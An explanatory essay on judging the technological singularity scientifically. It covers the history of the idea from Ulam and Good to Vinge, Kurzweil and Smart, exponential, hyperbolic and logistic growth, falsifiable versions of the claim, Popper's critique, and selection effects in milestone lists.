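# Studying accelerating change and the singularity scientifically: what a "singularity watcher" should ask of the evidence

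## The singularity idea and the position of the watcher

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point at which technical progress becomes too fast or too advanced for human affairs to continue as before. Most people who expect it think that machines more intelligent than humans will cause it. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as when one divides a constant by a number that shrinks to zero. Physicists also use the word, for example for the centre of a black hole. Opinions range from expecting a technological singularity within years to thinking the subject silly. A singularity watcher treats the technological singularity as an open question worth scientific study.

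### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" seems to have entered discussion of human history through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often attribute it to von Neumann. It takes up one sentence among anecdotes about von Neumann's talk and tastes, with no date, measure or cause attached. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War and about its course, but that he was wrong afterwards to think a new calamity very likely almost at once.

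In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) proposed a cause for accelerating progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster. However, better designers shorten the wait for the next improvement only if improvements do not become harder to find just as quickly, and Good's definition does not establish this. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess about its construction was better. He expected "vast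 artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the underlying worry to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, turned the idea into a public argument. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first publication on the subject. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.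 The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essential part of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. He listed four routes to such a mind: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge also named in advance an observation that would count against his view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he suggested that if no singularity were coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

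In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) proposed something more general, a law that progress speeds up because people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. He argues that success then attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself increases. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that another is ready by then to replace it. His main example is computing, where Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil counted this as the fifth method to drive computing forward, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected it to end by 2019 at the latest.

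To support the claim, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This series is measured, so anyone can dispute or extend it. Kurzweil then went further and said that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20 years of progress for the first, 40 for the second, and about 20,500 for the century. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Both totals assume that the doubling continues for ten decades in a row. Kurzweil does not define "a year of progress" outside computing in units that another person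 could count.

### Three shapes of growth

Accelerating change is change whose rate rises over time on some stated measure. Much of the disagreement about the singularity is about which curve the acceleration follows, and three kinds of curve matter most.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the time a quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 8 after thirty. Kurzweil illustrates this with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the crop of one large field. By the last square, the total is about 18 million trillion grains.

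In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the doubling time shrinks. Suppose a quantity takes 40 years to go from 1 to 2, then 20 years to reach 4, 10 years to reach 8, and 5 years to reach 16. If the pattern continues, the total of these waiting times approaches 80 years, and the fitted curve reaches infinity in year 80. Hyperbolic growth is the only one of the three with a singularity in the mathematical sense. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a trend that fits a hyperbolic curve well must break before the date of the singularity.

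Logistic growth is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling, as a population of bacteria does when it runs short of food. With a ceiling of 100 and a start at 1, a logistic series might run 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4 at ten-year intervals. The table compares the same three examples.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
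| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 16 | 13.9 | 2 |
| 60 | 64 | 39.3 | 4 |
| 70 | 128 | 56.4 | 8 |
| 80 | 256 | 72.1 | infinite |

For the first thirty years the exponential and logistic columns differ by less than a tenth, which is within the error of many real measurements. An observer in year 30 could not tell them apart by eye, although the exponential reaches 256 and the logistic never passes 100. The hyperbolic column is the slowest of the three for most of the period and overtakes the exponential only in the last few months. Kurzweil's computing curve climbs faster than a plain exponential because its doubling times shorten, but he says that growth stays finite and that the "rupture" exists only from the viewpoint of people who cannot keep up.

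### John Smart and the watcher

John Smart, a futurist in Los Angeles, built an organisation around watching for the singularity and started SingularityWatch.com in 1999. Edge's short profile, *John Smart*, describes the site as the first devoted to a fully multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. Much of its early text survives because Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, copied it to a mailing list for futurists. Under the heading "Just Who Is a Singularity Watcher?", Smart wrote that such a person is "not necessarily convinced (or happy!)" that the singularity will happen, but does not want its social effects to come as a surprise. He used the label loosely, and his list of important singularity watchers included Vinge and Kurzweil, neither of whom had much doubt that it would happen. Others also used the phrase, and by July 2003 E. Moritz had published an article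 called "Watching the Singularity Watchers", which appears in a list of links at WisdomPortal.

In May 2003 Smart spoke to about thirty people at a student residence at Stanford University. The links below Chou's notes on the talk, *Understanding the Singularity* (2003), label him "The Watcher (Intrigued Skeptic)". Smart ended with six questions for the audience. The first was what one would monitor, scan or measure today to see whether global computational change is on an S-curve or a J-curve. An S-curve is logistic growth. A J-curve keeps getting steeper, so the term covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth, and a full answer would have to distinguish between those too. It is still an excellent question, because it can be answered with an observation that somebody could make now, and the result could count against either curve.

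Smart had more or less answered the question before he asked it. According to Chou's notes, he told the audience earlier in the same talk that everything has limits except computation, which never slows down, and he put the technological singularity at about 2060. The text on his website that described watchers as unconvinced had also said that growth "must always continue to accelerate" and called the singularity "an inevitable near-future event".

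The clearest case is *What is the Singularity?*, the introduction to the subject that Smart (2001) wrote for the site. He took up the objection that growth in nature follows S-curves, because populations run out of resources, and that chip makers would reach a limit to miniaturisation around 2010. He called such arguments "astonishingly irrelevant" to information processing as a whole. His reason, close to Kurzweil's, was that computing had already moved through five physical forms in a century, from mechanical parts to integrated circuits, and each new form used less space, energy and material per calculation. This history is a fair reply to anyone who infers the end of all computing progress from the end of one kind of chip, but it does not make limits irrelevant. Four successful transitions are some evidence for a fifth, though they cannot show that there will always be another, or that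 it will arrive in time to keep the doubling time from lengthening. A watcher can check whether a new technology sustains the pace when an old one levels off, but Smart had ruled out in advance the kind of observation that Vinge, the believer, had offered as a warning sign.

Smart later became president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2003 that ran three conferences at Stanford between 2003 and 2005 and still exists as part of a larger institute. On its website, the foundation presents accelerating change as a universal process that runs from the first black holes to digital computers, but concedes that "science has yet to validate" several of the processes supposed to drive it. It also seeks money for a project on why technologies improve at different rates and which of their curves will level off. This project puts the 2003 question in a form that researchers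 could work on. Smart's own view has not become more tentative. The headline of an essay of his from May 2025, which Elon University lists under *Posts Tagged John M. Smart*, is an unqualified prediction that, beyond 2035, self-improving AI will be a new form of life that promotes human values.

A person can collect one-sided evidence without making any grand claim. A member of the computing department at Imperial College London kept a web page, *Singularity Indicators*, for news items that "generally serve to reinforce my view" that technology is moving faster and faster. The page is commendably open about this, and every item may well be true. But a list that admits only supporting items will grow whether or not progress is accelerating. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how someone chose the data rather than from what they are studying.

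### Believers and dismissers

A singularitarian believes that the singularity is coming and often works to bring it about or steer it. Some also believe it will be good. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon gives this belief as one reason he rejects the label, since a change that large could bring "both wonder and horror". The more careful believers agree that a good outcome is not guaranteed. The Singularity Institute, a research group founded in 2000 to work on advanced AI, wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to make the consequences good. It added that there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were already fixed. It also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law alone would not be enough. Such believers are right that one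 can prepare for an event without knowing its date, and that waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. The danger is that preparation takes the event for granted, and after some years few people involved have much reason to ask whether it will happen.

The dismisser thinks the question is not worth studying. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, spoke at a meeting on the singularity where a computer scientist could not get a small swarm of robots to work because of wireless network problems. Shermer's *In the Year 9595* concluded that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, was amazed that clever people believe in the singularity, just as he was amazed that a geneticist believes in the resurrection of Jesus. The philosopher Nordmann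 (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argued more specifically that people follow the idea of exponential growth to its logical end and are so struck by the result that they forget to doubt it.

History gives dismissers considerable support. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and a forecast that moves back a decade every decade deserves ridicule. Nordmann's complaint also identifies a real error, since the logistic column in the table shows how badly a true exponential record can mislead. But failed dates are much better evidence about the people who set them than about whether the event can happen, and a faulty wireless link is no evidence about that at all. Shermer's joke is also flawed because he names nothing short of the event itself that would lead him to withdraw it.

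Many people who doubt the singularity have still engaged with the details. When a magazine writer called the singularity a faith-based initiative, the futurist George Dvorsky took offence and sought out Ramez Naam, an author whom the same article had described as a sceptic. They debated the question in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a position between dismissal and watching. He thought so little was known about the singularity that there was not much worth saying about it. He considered it reasonable for a few people to devote their lives to it, as a few should worry about asteroids, while everyone else got on with other things. His argument about how many people should watch depends on how little was known at the time, so better measurements would weaken it.

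### The order of an investigation

Answering Smart's question to the Stanford audience takes several steps, and their order matters. A watcher first turns "the singularity" into particular claims that observations could contradict, because the word has several meanings and a failure under one can be mistaken for a success under another. The watcher then chooses a measure before seeing which one gives the most exciting curve, fits exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves to the data, and checks each against later data not used in the fitting. A good fit doesn't establish the cause, so the supposed mechanism, AI that speeds up the improvement of AI, needs its own test. If the mechanism works on a large scale, it should have measurable effects on output, wages and investment, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for these. Throughout, the watcher records dated forecasts with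 probabilities and scores them all when the dates arrive, including the failures. Finally, the watcher decides how far to change their mind based on how much more probable the findings would be if a singularity were coming than if it were not.

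## Turning "the singularity" into claims that can fail

By 2010, "technological singularity" had at least nine meanings in print, which Sandberg listed in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Four account for most of the debate. Accelerating change, which he attributes to Kurzweil and Smart, is exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by economic and social change. An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. The emergence of superintelligence, the Singularity Institute's sense, means the arrival of minds much smarter than any human, and it doesn't require a feedback loop. A prediction horizon, Vinge's sense, is a point beyond which people cannot foresee events, because change is too fast or the minds behind it are too much smarter than ours.

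The other five meanings are less common. Some writers mean self-improving technology in general, where better tools of any kind shorten the work on the next ones. Some mean a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity. Others mean a complexity disaster, a crisis in a world whose growing connections increase both payoffs and instability. In one old usage, the singularity is the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where growth is fastest and about to slow. The fifth meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, consider plausible.

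Sandberg warned that writers often conflate these meanings, even though the events they describe might only coincide. Suppose growth in computing levelled off in 2035. Someone who meant the inflexion point could say the singularity had arrived, while someone who shared Smart's view that computation never slows down would have been wrong. Each meaning also has local and global versions, and fast and slow ones. A single laboratory's system might advance rapidly within days, or the whole economy might change over decades. A watcher would look for evidence of the local version in the laboratory's records and of the global version in national accounts.

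In a 2007 post for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a shorter scheme of three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one. The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its bolder claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let people date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of the event horizon school is that smarter minds will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. Its bolder claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is Good's loop, which enhanced humans could drive as well as machines. Its bolder claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size,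 as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each triggered only 0.9 of another on average, the chain would die out after about ten improvements.

Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such AI will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the curve. If the curve did continue unchanged, that would support the strong form of accelerating change and count against the other two. No result could confirm all three strong claims, so no one can consistently accept both Kurzweil's precise dates and Vinge's unknowable future.

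Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, looked for what the careful accounts have in common and arrived at a formula in which singularity equals acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. The formula is useful because a critic needs to reject only one part, as the physicist Eric Chaisson does. He accepts acceleration, which he tracks with a measure of energy flow, and he accepts superintelligence as the next step in evolution. But he rejects discontinuity because he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones, such as the emergence of life. His objection is about importance on a cosmic scale, so a particular series, such as economic output, could still break sharply with its past.

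Two parts of the formula must be more precise before anyone can test them. Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, but a break spread over decades is hard to tell from ordinary growth. Eden also defines superintelligence as the level at which IQ and similar measures stop meaning anything, so those measures can't be used to detect it. Newspapers often confuse two scenarios that Eden separates, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do, by merging with their technology. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, so a computer's record score on a test is little evidence about brain implants.

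### What each claim predicts

The table lists the claims most important to test. The last column shows what else would have to be true if each claim were true.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yearly gains on a named measure keep getting bigger | Gains level off or shrink for many years | None of the other claims |
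| Superintelligence | Machines or enhanced people outperform the best unaided humans at nearly all intellectual work | Progress stalls below that level despite far more computing power and research | None of the others; steady progress could get there |
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI, and each round is quicker than the last | AI does most of the research and the rounds get no quicker | Acceleration in AI, and superintelligence unless a limit comes first |
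| Discontinuity | A named series leaves its old trend for good within a stated period | Superhuman AI arrives and the series stays on trend | None of the others; a war can also break a trend |
| Prediction horizon | Forecasts get much worse as superhuman minds take over progress | Forecasts hold up as well as before | Superintelligence, in Vinge's version |
| Inflexion point | Growth peaks at a stated time and then slows | Growth is still speeding up long after that time | Acceleration before the peak and none after it |
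| Infinite progress | A quantity becomes infinite on a finite date | The date passes and the quantity is still finite | Acceleration and discontinuity |

Superintelligence does not imply acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so for a long time the machines all look equally stupid. Then the machines cross the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and everybody is astonished, even though progress has not sped up. A watcher should therefore be careful about treating reports of surprise, even from experts, as evidence of acceleration.

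One version of a claim can also fail without ruling out the others. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better AI software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both plus faster chip production. If software improvements were too weak to sustain an explosion on their own, the versions that include chips could still happen, though probably more slowly because chip factories take years to build.

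The claim that progress will become infinite is the easiest to refute, but refuting it achieves the least. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten says he knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. He's right to doubt it, but Vinge had already written in 1998 that his version did not imply that anything would become infinite. Felten accepts that rejecting a literal singularity leaves open what the singularity is.

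### The prediction horizon

Vinge's own claim is much harder to test. If nobody can know what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, then every outcome fits the claim. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. They most often criticized the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis.

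In his replies, Vinge fell back on saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that its existence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he said that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him. The milder claim is an improvement because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. If people made five-year forecasts about technology every year, their errors should grow as superhuman minds took over more of the work. If the errors did not grow, that would count against Vinge's claim.

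Even the strong version allows some predictions. Its usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can foresee without playing as well as it does. But a weak player can safely bet that Deep Blue will beat them. Similarly, someone who knows a superior mind's goal may be able to predict roughly where it will end up without knowing how it will get there.

Before the horizon, a watcher can test whether superhuman intelligence is on its way, and Vinge gave several signs to look for. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work until lasting technological unemployment set in. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster, and thought the time they took had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that this could be his own imagination fading with age. In 1998 he added that the best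 research groups would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, and that engineers would build very large systems by non-deterministic, "biological" methods. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. Neural networks fit this well, since they learn from data and nobody writes out their behaviour line by line, though they came to dominate somewhat later than he guessed. How well they fit is partly a matter of taste, however, because "best described in biological terms" is a loose description.

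Vinge also imagined a world in which he was wrong, governed by a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would add the same amount to that maximum, so if hardware power doubled every two years, the maximum would rise linearly. He conceded that he had bungled the rule by not saying how to measure effectiveness. With such a measure, it would be an excellent rival hypothesis to the singularity.

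A watcher can use these signs to test whether superhuman minds are approaching, but they can't show whether humans would understand the world after such minds appeared, so the watcher has to leave that part of Vinge's claim open.

### Popper on laws and trends

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, raised a more basic objection in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can predict its course, and used Marx as his main example. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out his reasoning in five steps: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history; no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow; so nobody can predict the future course of history; so there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics; and so historicism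 fails. Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not foresee later advances in farming.

The singularity is largely a prediction about the growth of knowledge, but the argument works best against predictions of what people will discover. Nobody in 2001 could have described the best chip designs of 2020, because describing them would have meant inventing them. Kurzweil could forecast how much computing a thousand dollars would buy, however, since this requires no knowledge of the designs.

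Popper had another objection to forecasts of that kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it, a scientific law is universal, while a trend only describes what has happened under particular conditions and may stop or reverse when they change. Popper named technical progress as one of the trends that people mistake for laws. Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns are both trends in this sense, although they are called laws. According to a passage that Farnam Street quotes, watching a single caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not help anyone foresee that it will turn into a butterfly. An entomologist can foresee this after seeing other caterpillars do so, but we have only one technological civilisation to observe.

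This is a strong reason not to extend a curve on faith, but the subject can still be studied, because Popper allowed conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". He thought that science could make unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. Much of the singularity argument is conditional. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, and if improvements do not become harder to find as fast as research effort grows, then AI progress will speed up. Researchers can check each "if" separately. A bare date, such as Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, is what Popper called a prophecy. Such a date can at least turn out wrong, but a trend alone is not enough reason to believe it.

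Popper's argument also counts against people who confidently dismiss the singularity. Anyone who says that machines will never outthink people is predicting that nobody will ever discover how to build such a machine, which is a forecast about future knowledge.

Popper also criticized how Marxists responded when their predictions failed. Marx's theory placed the revolution in the most advanced capitalist country. When it came in backward Russia, some followers credited Lenin's unique genius, although the theory left no room for individual genius. Rescuing a theory can be legitimate, however. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Other astronomers then found Neptune. The supposition was respectable because it could have failed. When a singularity forecaster misses a date,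 the explanation should likewise predict something new that others can check, which "progress was slower than expected" does not do.

### The comparison with religion

Other critics examine why people believe in the singularity. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classify beliefs about important, unseen things by what supports them. They find that neither rational argument nor observation supports belief in the singularity, and conclude that believers are fideists, people who rest a belief on faith alone. In her chapter *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks whether the hope of living on as software is science or faith. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief in transcendent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and finds this belief in sources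 as different as *Rolling Stone* and US government reports.

Geraci explains where a belief came from and why it spread, but not whether it is true. The Bringsjords' charge of fideism is more serious because it concerns evidence. It depends on there being no good evidence, which can change. A believer who had only faith in 2011 may have measurements now. The charge also fits Smart's "inevitable near-future event" much better than it fits a person who has said in advance what would change their mind. That person is not a fideist, even if they expect the singularity next year.

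Eden replies that critics often attack the plots of films instead of the hypotheses that researchers have put forward. In *The Terminator*, a malevolent AI sends robots to hunt people down, but most serious writers on the subject reject that story and worry about AI that is indifferent to people. Eden complains that some critics have even attributed film plots to authors who had disowned them. The complaint is fair, but its examples of misattribution come from journalism, and it doesn't answer the Bringsjords' question about what evidence there is. Yudkowsky similarly complained that readers who met the idea third-hand came away with none of his three theses, only the impression of a "geek religion".

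The best reply came from Vinge, who took the suspicion seriously. In 1998 he wrote that he had probably been drawn to the subject by a hope that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge found the argument appealing, but noted that many of the most persuasive ideologies have made both claims, whether or not they were true. He added that both are sometimes true, so "we must watch events as they actually unfold". He offered this as a remedy for a bias towards belief, but it would work equally well for a bias against it.

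### Rewriting "the singularity is near"

"The singularity is near", familiar as the title of a book by Kurzweil, cannot be proved false because "near" sets no deadline and "the singularity" could mean any of nine things. To make the claim testable, one has to choose one meaning, then specify a quantity, a threshold, a date, a data source and a result that would refute it.

The global version of accelerating change can be tested using total world output after inflation. A threshold can be drawn from a comment below the Princeton CITP post, where the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether there is room for growth of 10 or even 100 per cent a year, and says that most people would count a very large rise in growth rates as a singularity. Ten per cent is an adequate threshold, though the economist William Nordhaus has used a stricter 20. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate, the world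 economy doubles in about 23 years, compared with a little over seven at 10 per cent.

One year of 10 per cent growth would be too easy to reach. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 80 and it recovered to 100 the next year, growth in that year would be 25 per cent without any progress. A five-year average is a better test, but a recovery can still push it above 10 per cent. After a fall of one third, a full recovery in the first year followed by four years at 3 per cent gives an average of 11 per cent. Measuring from the previous peak fixes this. Five years at 10 per cent multiply output by 1.61, so output must reach 1.61 times its previous peak.

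For the date, one can take Kurzweil's. According to LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the subject, he puts the singularity in 2045. The World Bank's series for world GDP in constant dollars can supply the data, and since statisticians revise such figures, the claim should fix which edition counts. The slogan then becomes:

> In at least one year up to and including 2045, inflation-adjusted world GDP will be at least 1.61 times its highest level from five or more years earlier, according to the World Bank figures available at the end of 2047.

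If no year qualifies, the claim is false. No excuse about what "near" meant can save it.

Nothing can refute the claim for most of the time until its last five-year period, which runs from 2040 to 2045. Someone who expects growth to rise gradually can fix this by adding a checkpoint. If the growth rate climbed by the same proportion each year, from 3 per cent in 2026 to 10 per cent in 2041, it would be a little over 5 per cent in 2033. Growth still at 3 per cent that year would count against a gradual rise. Someone who expects a sudden jump can't accept this checkpoint and has to look for early signs elsewhere, most obviously in AI research.

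Even if the growth prediction fails in 2045, some of the other claims could still be true. Superintelligent machines might exist in an economy that grew slowly because laws, factories or customers limited their effect. GDP may also miss some kinds of progress, for instance if AI made free services much better without anyone paying more. People who think this would hide a singularity should choose a different measure now, before anyone knows which measure would support their view.

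## Choosing a measure of change

People who distrust world output as a measure of change have proposed others, including lists of great events, flows of energy, counts of inventions and their own memories. A usable measure meets four conditions. The watcher chooses it before looking at the results. Its unit stays the same size throughout. It covers a defined population of events that somebody else could find and count again. Finally, a rise or fall in the measure makes the claim being tested more or less likely.

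The first condition matters because there are many series to choose from. Suppose a watcher plots twenty unrelated series, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of seeming to accelerate by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If the watcher publishes only that one, readers cannot tell from the chart that it was picked from twenty.

Smart showed his Stanford audience a series that does well on the first three conditions. According to Chou's notes, the chemist Richard Dickerson observed in 1977 that the number of proteins with a known three-dimensional structure had grown from 1 to 23 in sixteen years. His formula for this growth implied 12,066 structures by 27 March 2001, when the public databank held 12,123. A solved structure is a clear unit, and anyone can count the entries. However, the series follows one kind of laboratory work, so it has little bearing on whether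 machines will outthink people. Smart also chose this example knowing that the forecast had come true, and speakers rarely present forecasts that failed.

### Lists of milestones

The most familiar evidence for accelerating change is a list of major events that come closer and closer together. In 1977 the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day stands for 38 million years and each second for about 440 years. Dinosaurs appear in the last week of December, and all of written history takes about twelve seconds. Smart presented the calendar as a J-shaped curve. But the calendar only rescales time, and the J comes from the events Sagan chose to mark. An astronomer who marked only the formation of galaxies would fill the early months and leave December nearly empty.

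Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, from his 2005 book, looks more like a measurement. It plots each event by how long ago it happened and how much time passed before the next one. In its best-known form both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line from the early universe down to the computer.

A list can produce such a line without any acceleration in the world. Suppose someone remembers one important event from each power of ten:

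| Years before the list was made | Wait until the next event, in years |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | none yet |

Each wait is nine tenths of the event's age, so the points lie on a straight line on a log-log chart. If the pattern continued, the next waits would be 90 years, 9 years and about 11 months, shrinking towards zero in the year the list was made. History would seem to converge on 2026 in a list made in 2026, and on 1826 in a list made in 1826 with events from 1726, 826 and so on.

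The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil's chart stopped some thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly added that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800. This happens because the horizontal axis counts back from the present, so any straight line of shrinking intervals between events must end there. Kelly's own explanation, exponential growth, is less accurate because an exponential curve has no special date.

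The objection removes the chart as evidence for the singularity, but it doesn't make the singularity any less likely than it was before the chart. In 2026 a reader of Kelly's newsletter told him that the singularity had always been about a sudden change in how things are organised, not about rates. Kelly agreed, and said that such a change could come any day.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested why people might make lists of this kind. He first compiled his own, in which each interval is half the one before, from the spread of modern humans about 41,000 years before 2040 to the personal computer and the web. The list converges on 2040 and includes a place for 2020, which was still in the future, with no event assigned to it. Schmidhuber warned readers that he was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence, and might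 have picked the events to fit that wish. He also suspected a more general cause, which is that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to the period from four to eight, so important events always seem to crowd towards the present. A historian in 1525 could have noted printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540.

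### Do independent lists help?

Defenders reply that separate lists agree, even if one person's list may be biased. The strongest case comes from the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev, whose *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) compared two lists made at about the same time. Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva, compiled 27 milestones, which Kurzweil used for one of his charts. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled 20. Neither knew of the other's work, and they used no sources in common. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Yet when Korotayev fitted a curve to each list, the curve for Modis's reached infinity in 2029 and the curve for Panov's in 2027.

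For Modis's list, the fitted curve is approximately

> milestones per year = 2 ÷ (years left until 2029)

and it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rate. Around the year 29, for example, there were 2,000 years left, so the formula gives one milestone per thousand years. In 1829 it gives one per century. The formula for Panov's list is almost the same.

This agreement is real, but the way people make lists can explain it. Under the formula, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time that remains. In Modis's list, every wait except the last is between a third and three quarters of the age of the milestone before it. Modis and Panov chose different events but spaced them in much the same way, as Schmidhuber's account of memory would predict. The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because the dates run from billions of years ago to living memory. Even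 if the typical wait were wrong by a factor of two, the curve would still account for about 98 per cent of the variation.

Most of the list cannot help to fix the date, because moving the singularity by twenty years changes the interval between it and the invention of agriculture by only about 0.2 per cent. The date therefore depends on the last few entries, and also on the method. On slides for a talk, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), Korotayev gave 2004 as the date of what he called the Panov–Diakonov singularity, 23 years earlier than the date from his own fit to Panov's list.

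The lists also have no consistent standard for what counts as one milestone. Modis's entry for 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, developments that span some 200 million years. Yet he puts the steam engine and the automobile, which he dates 125 years apart, in separate milestones. If he had divided the older entry as finely as the recent ones, much of the acceleration would have disappeared.

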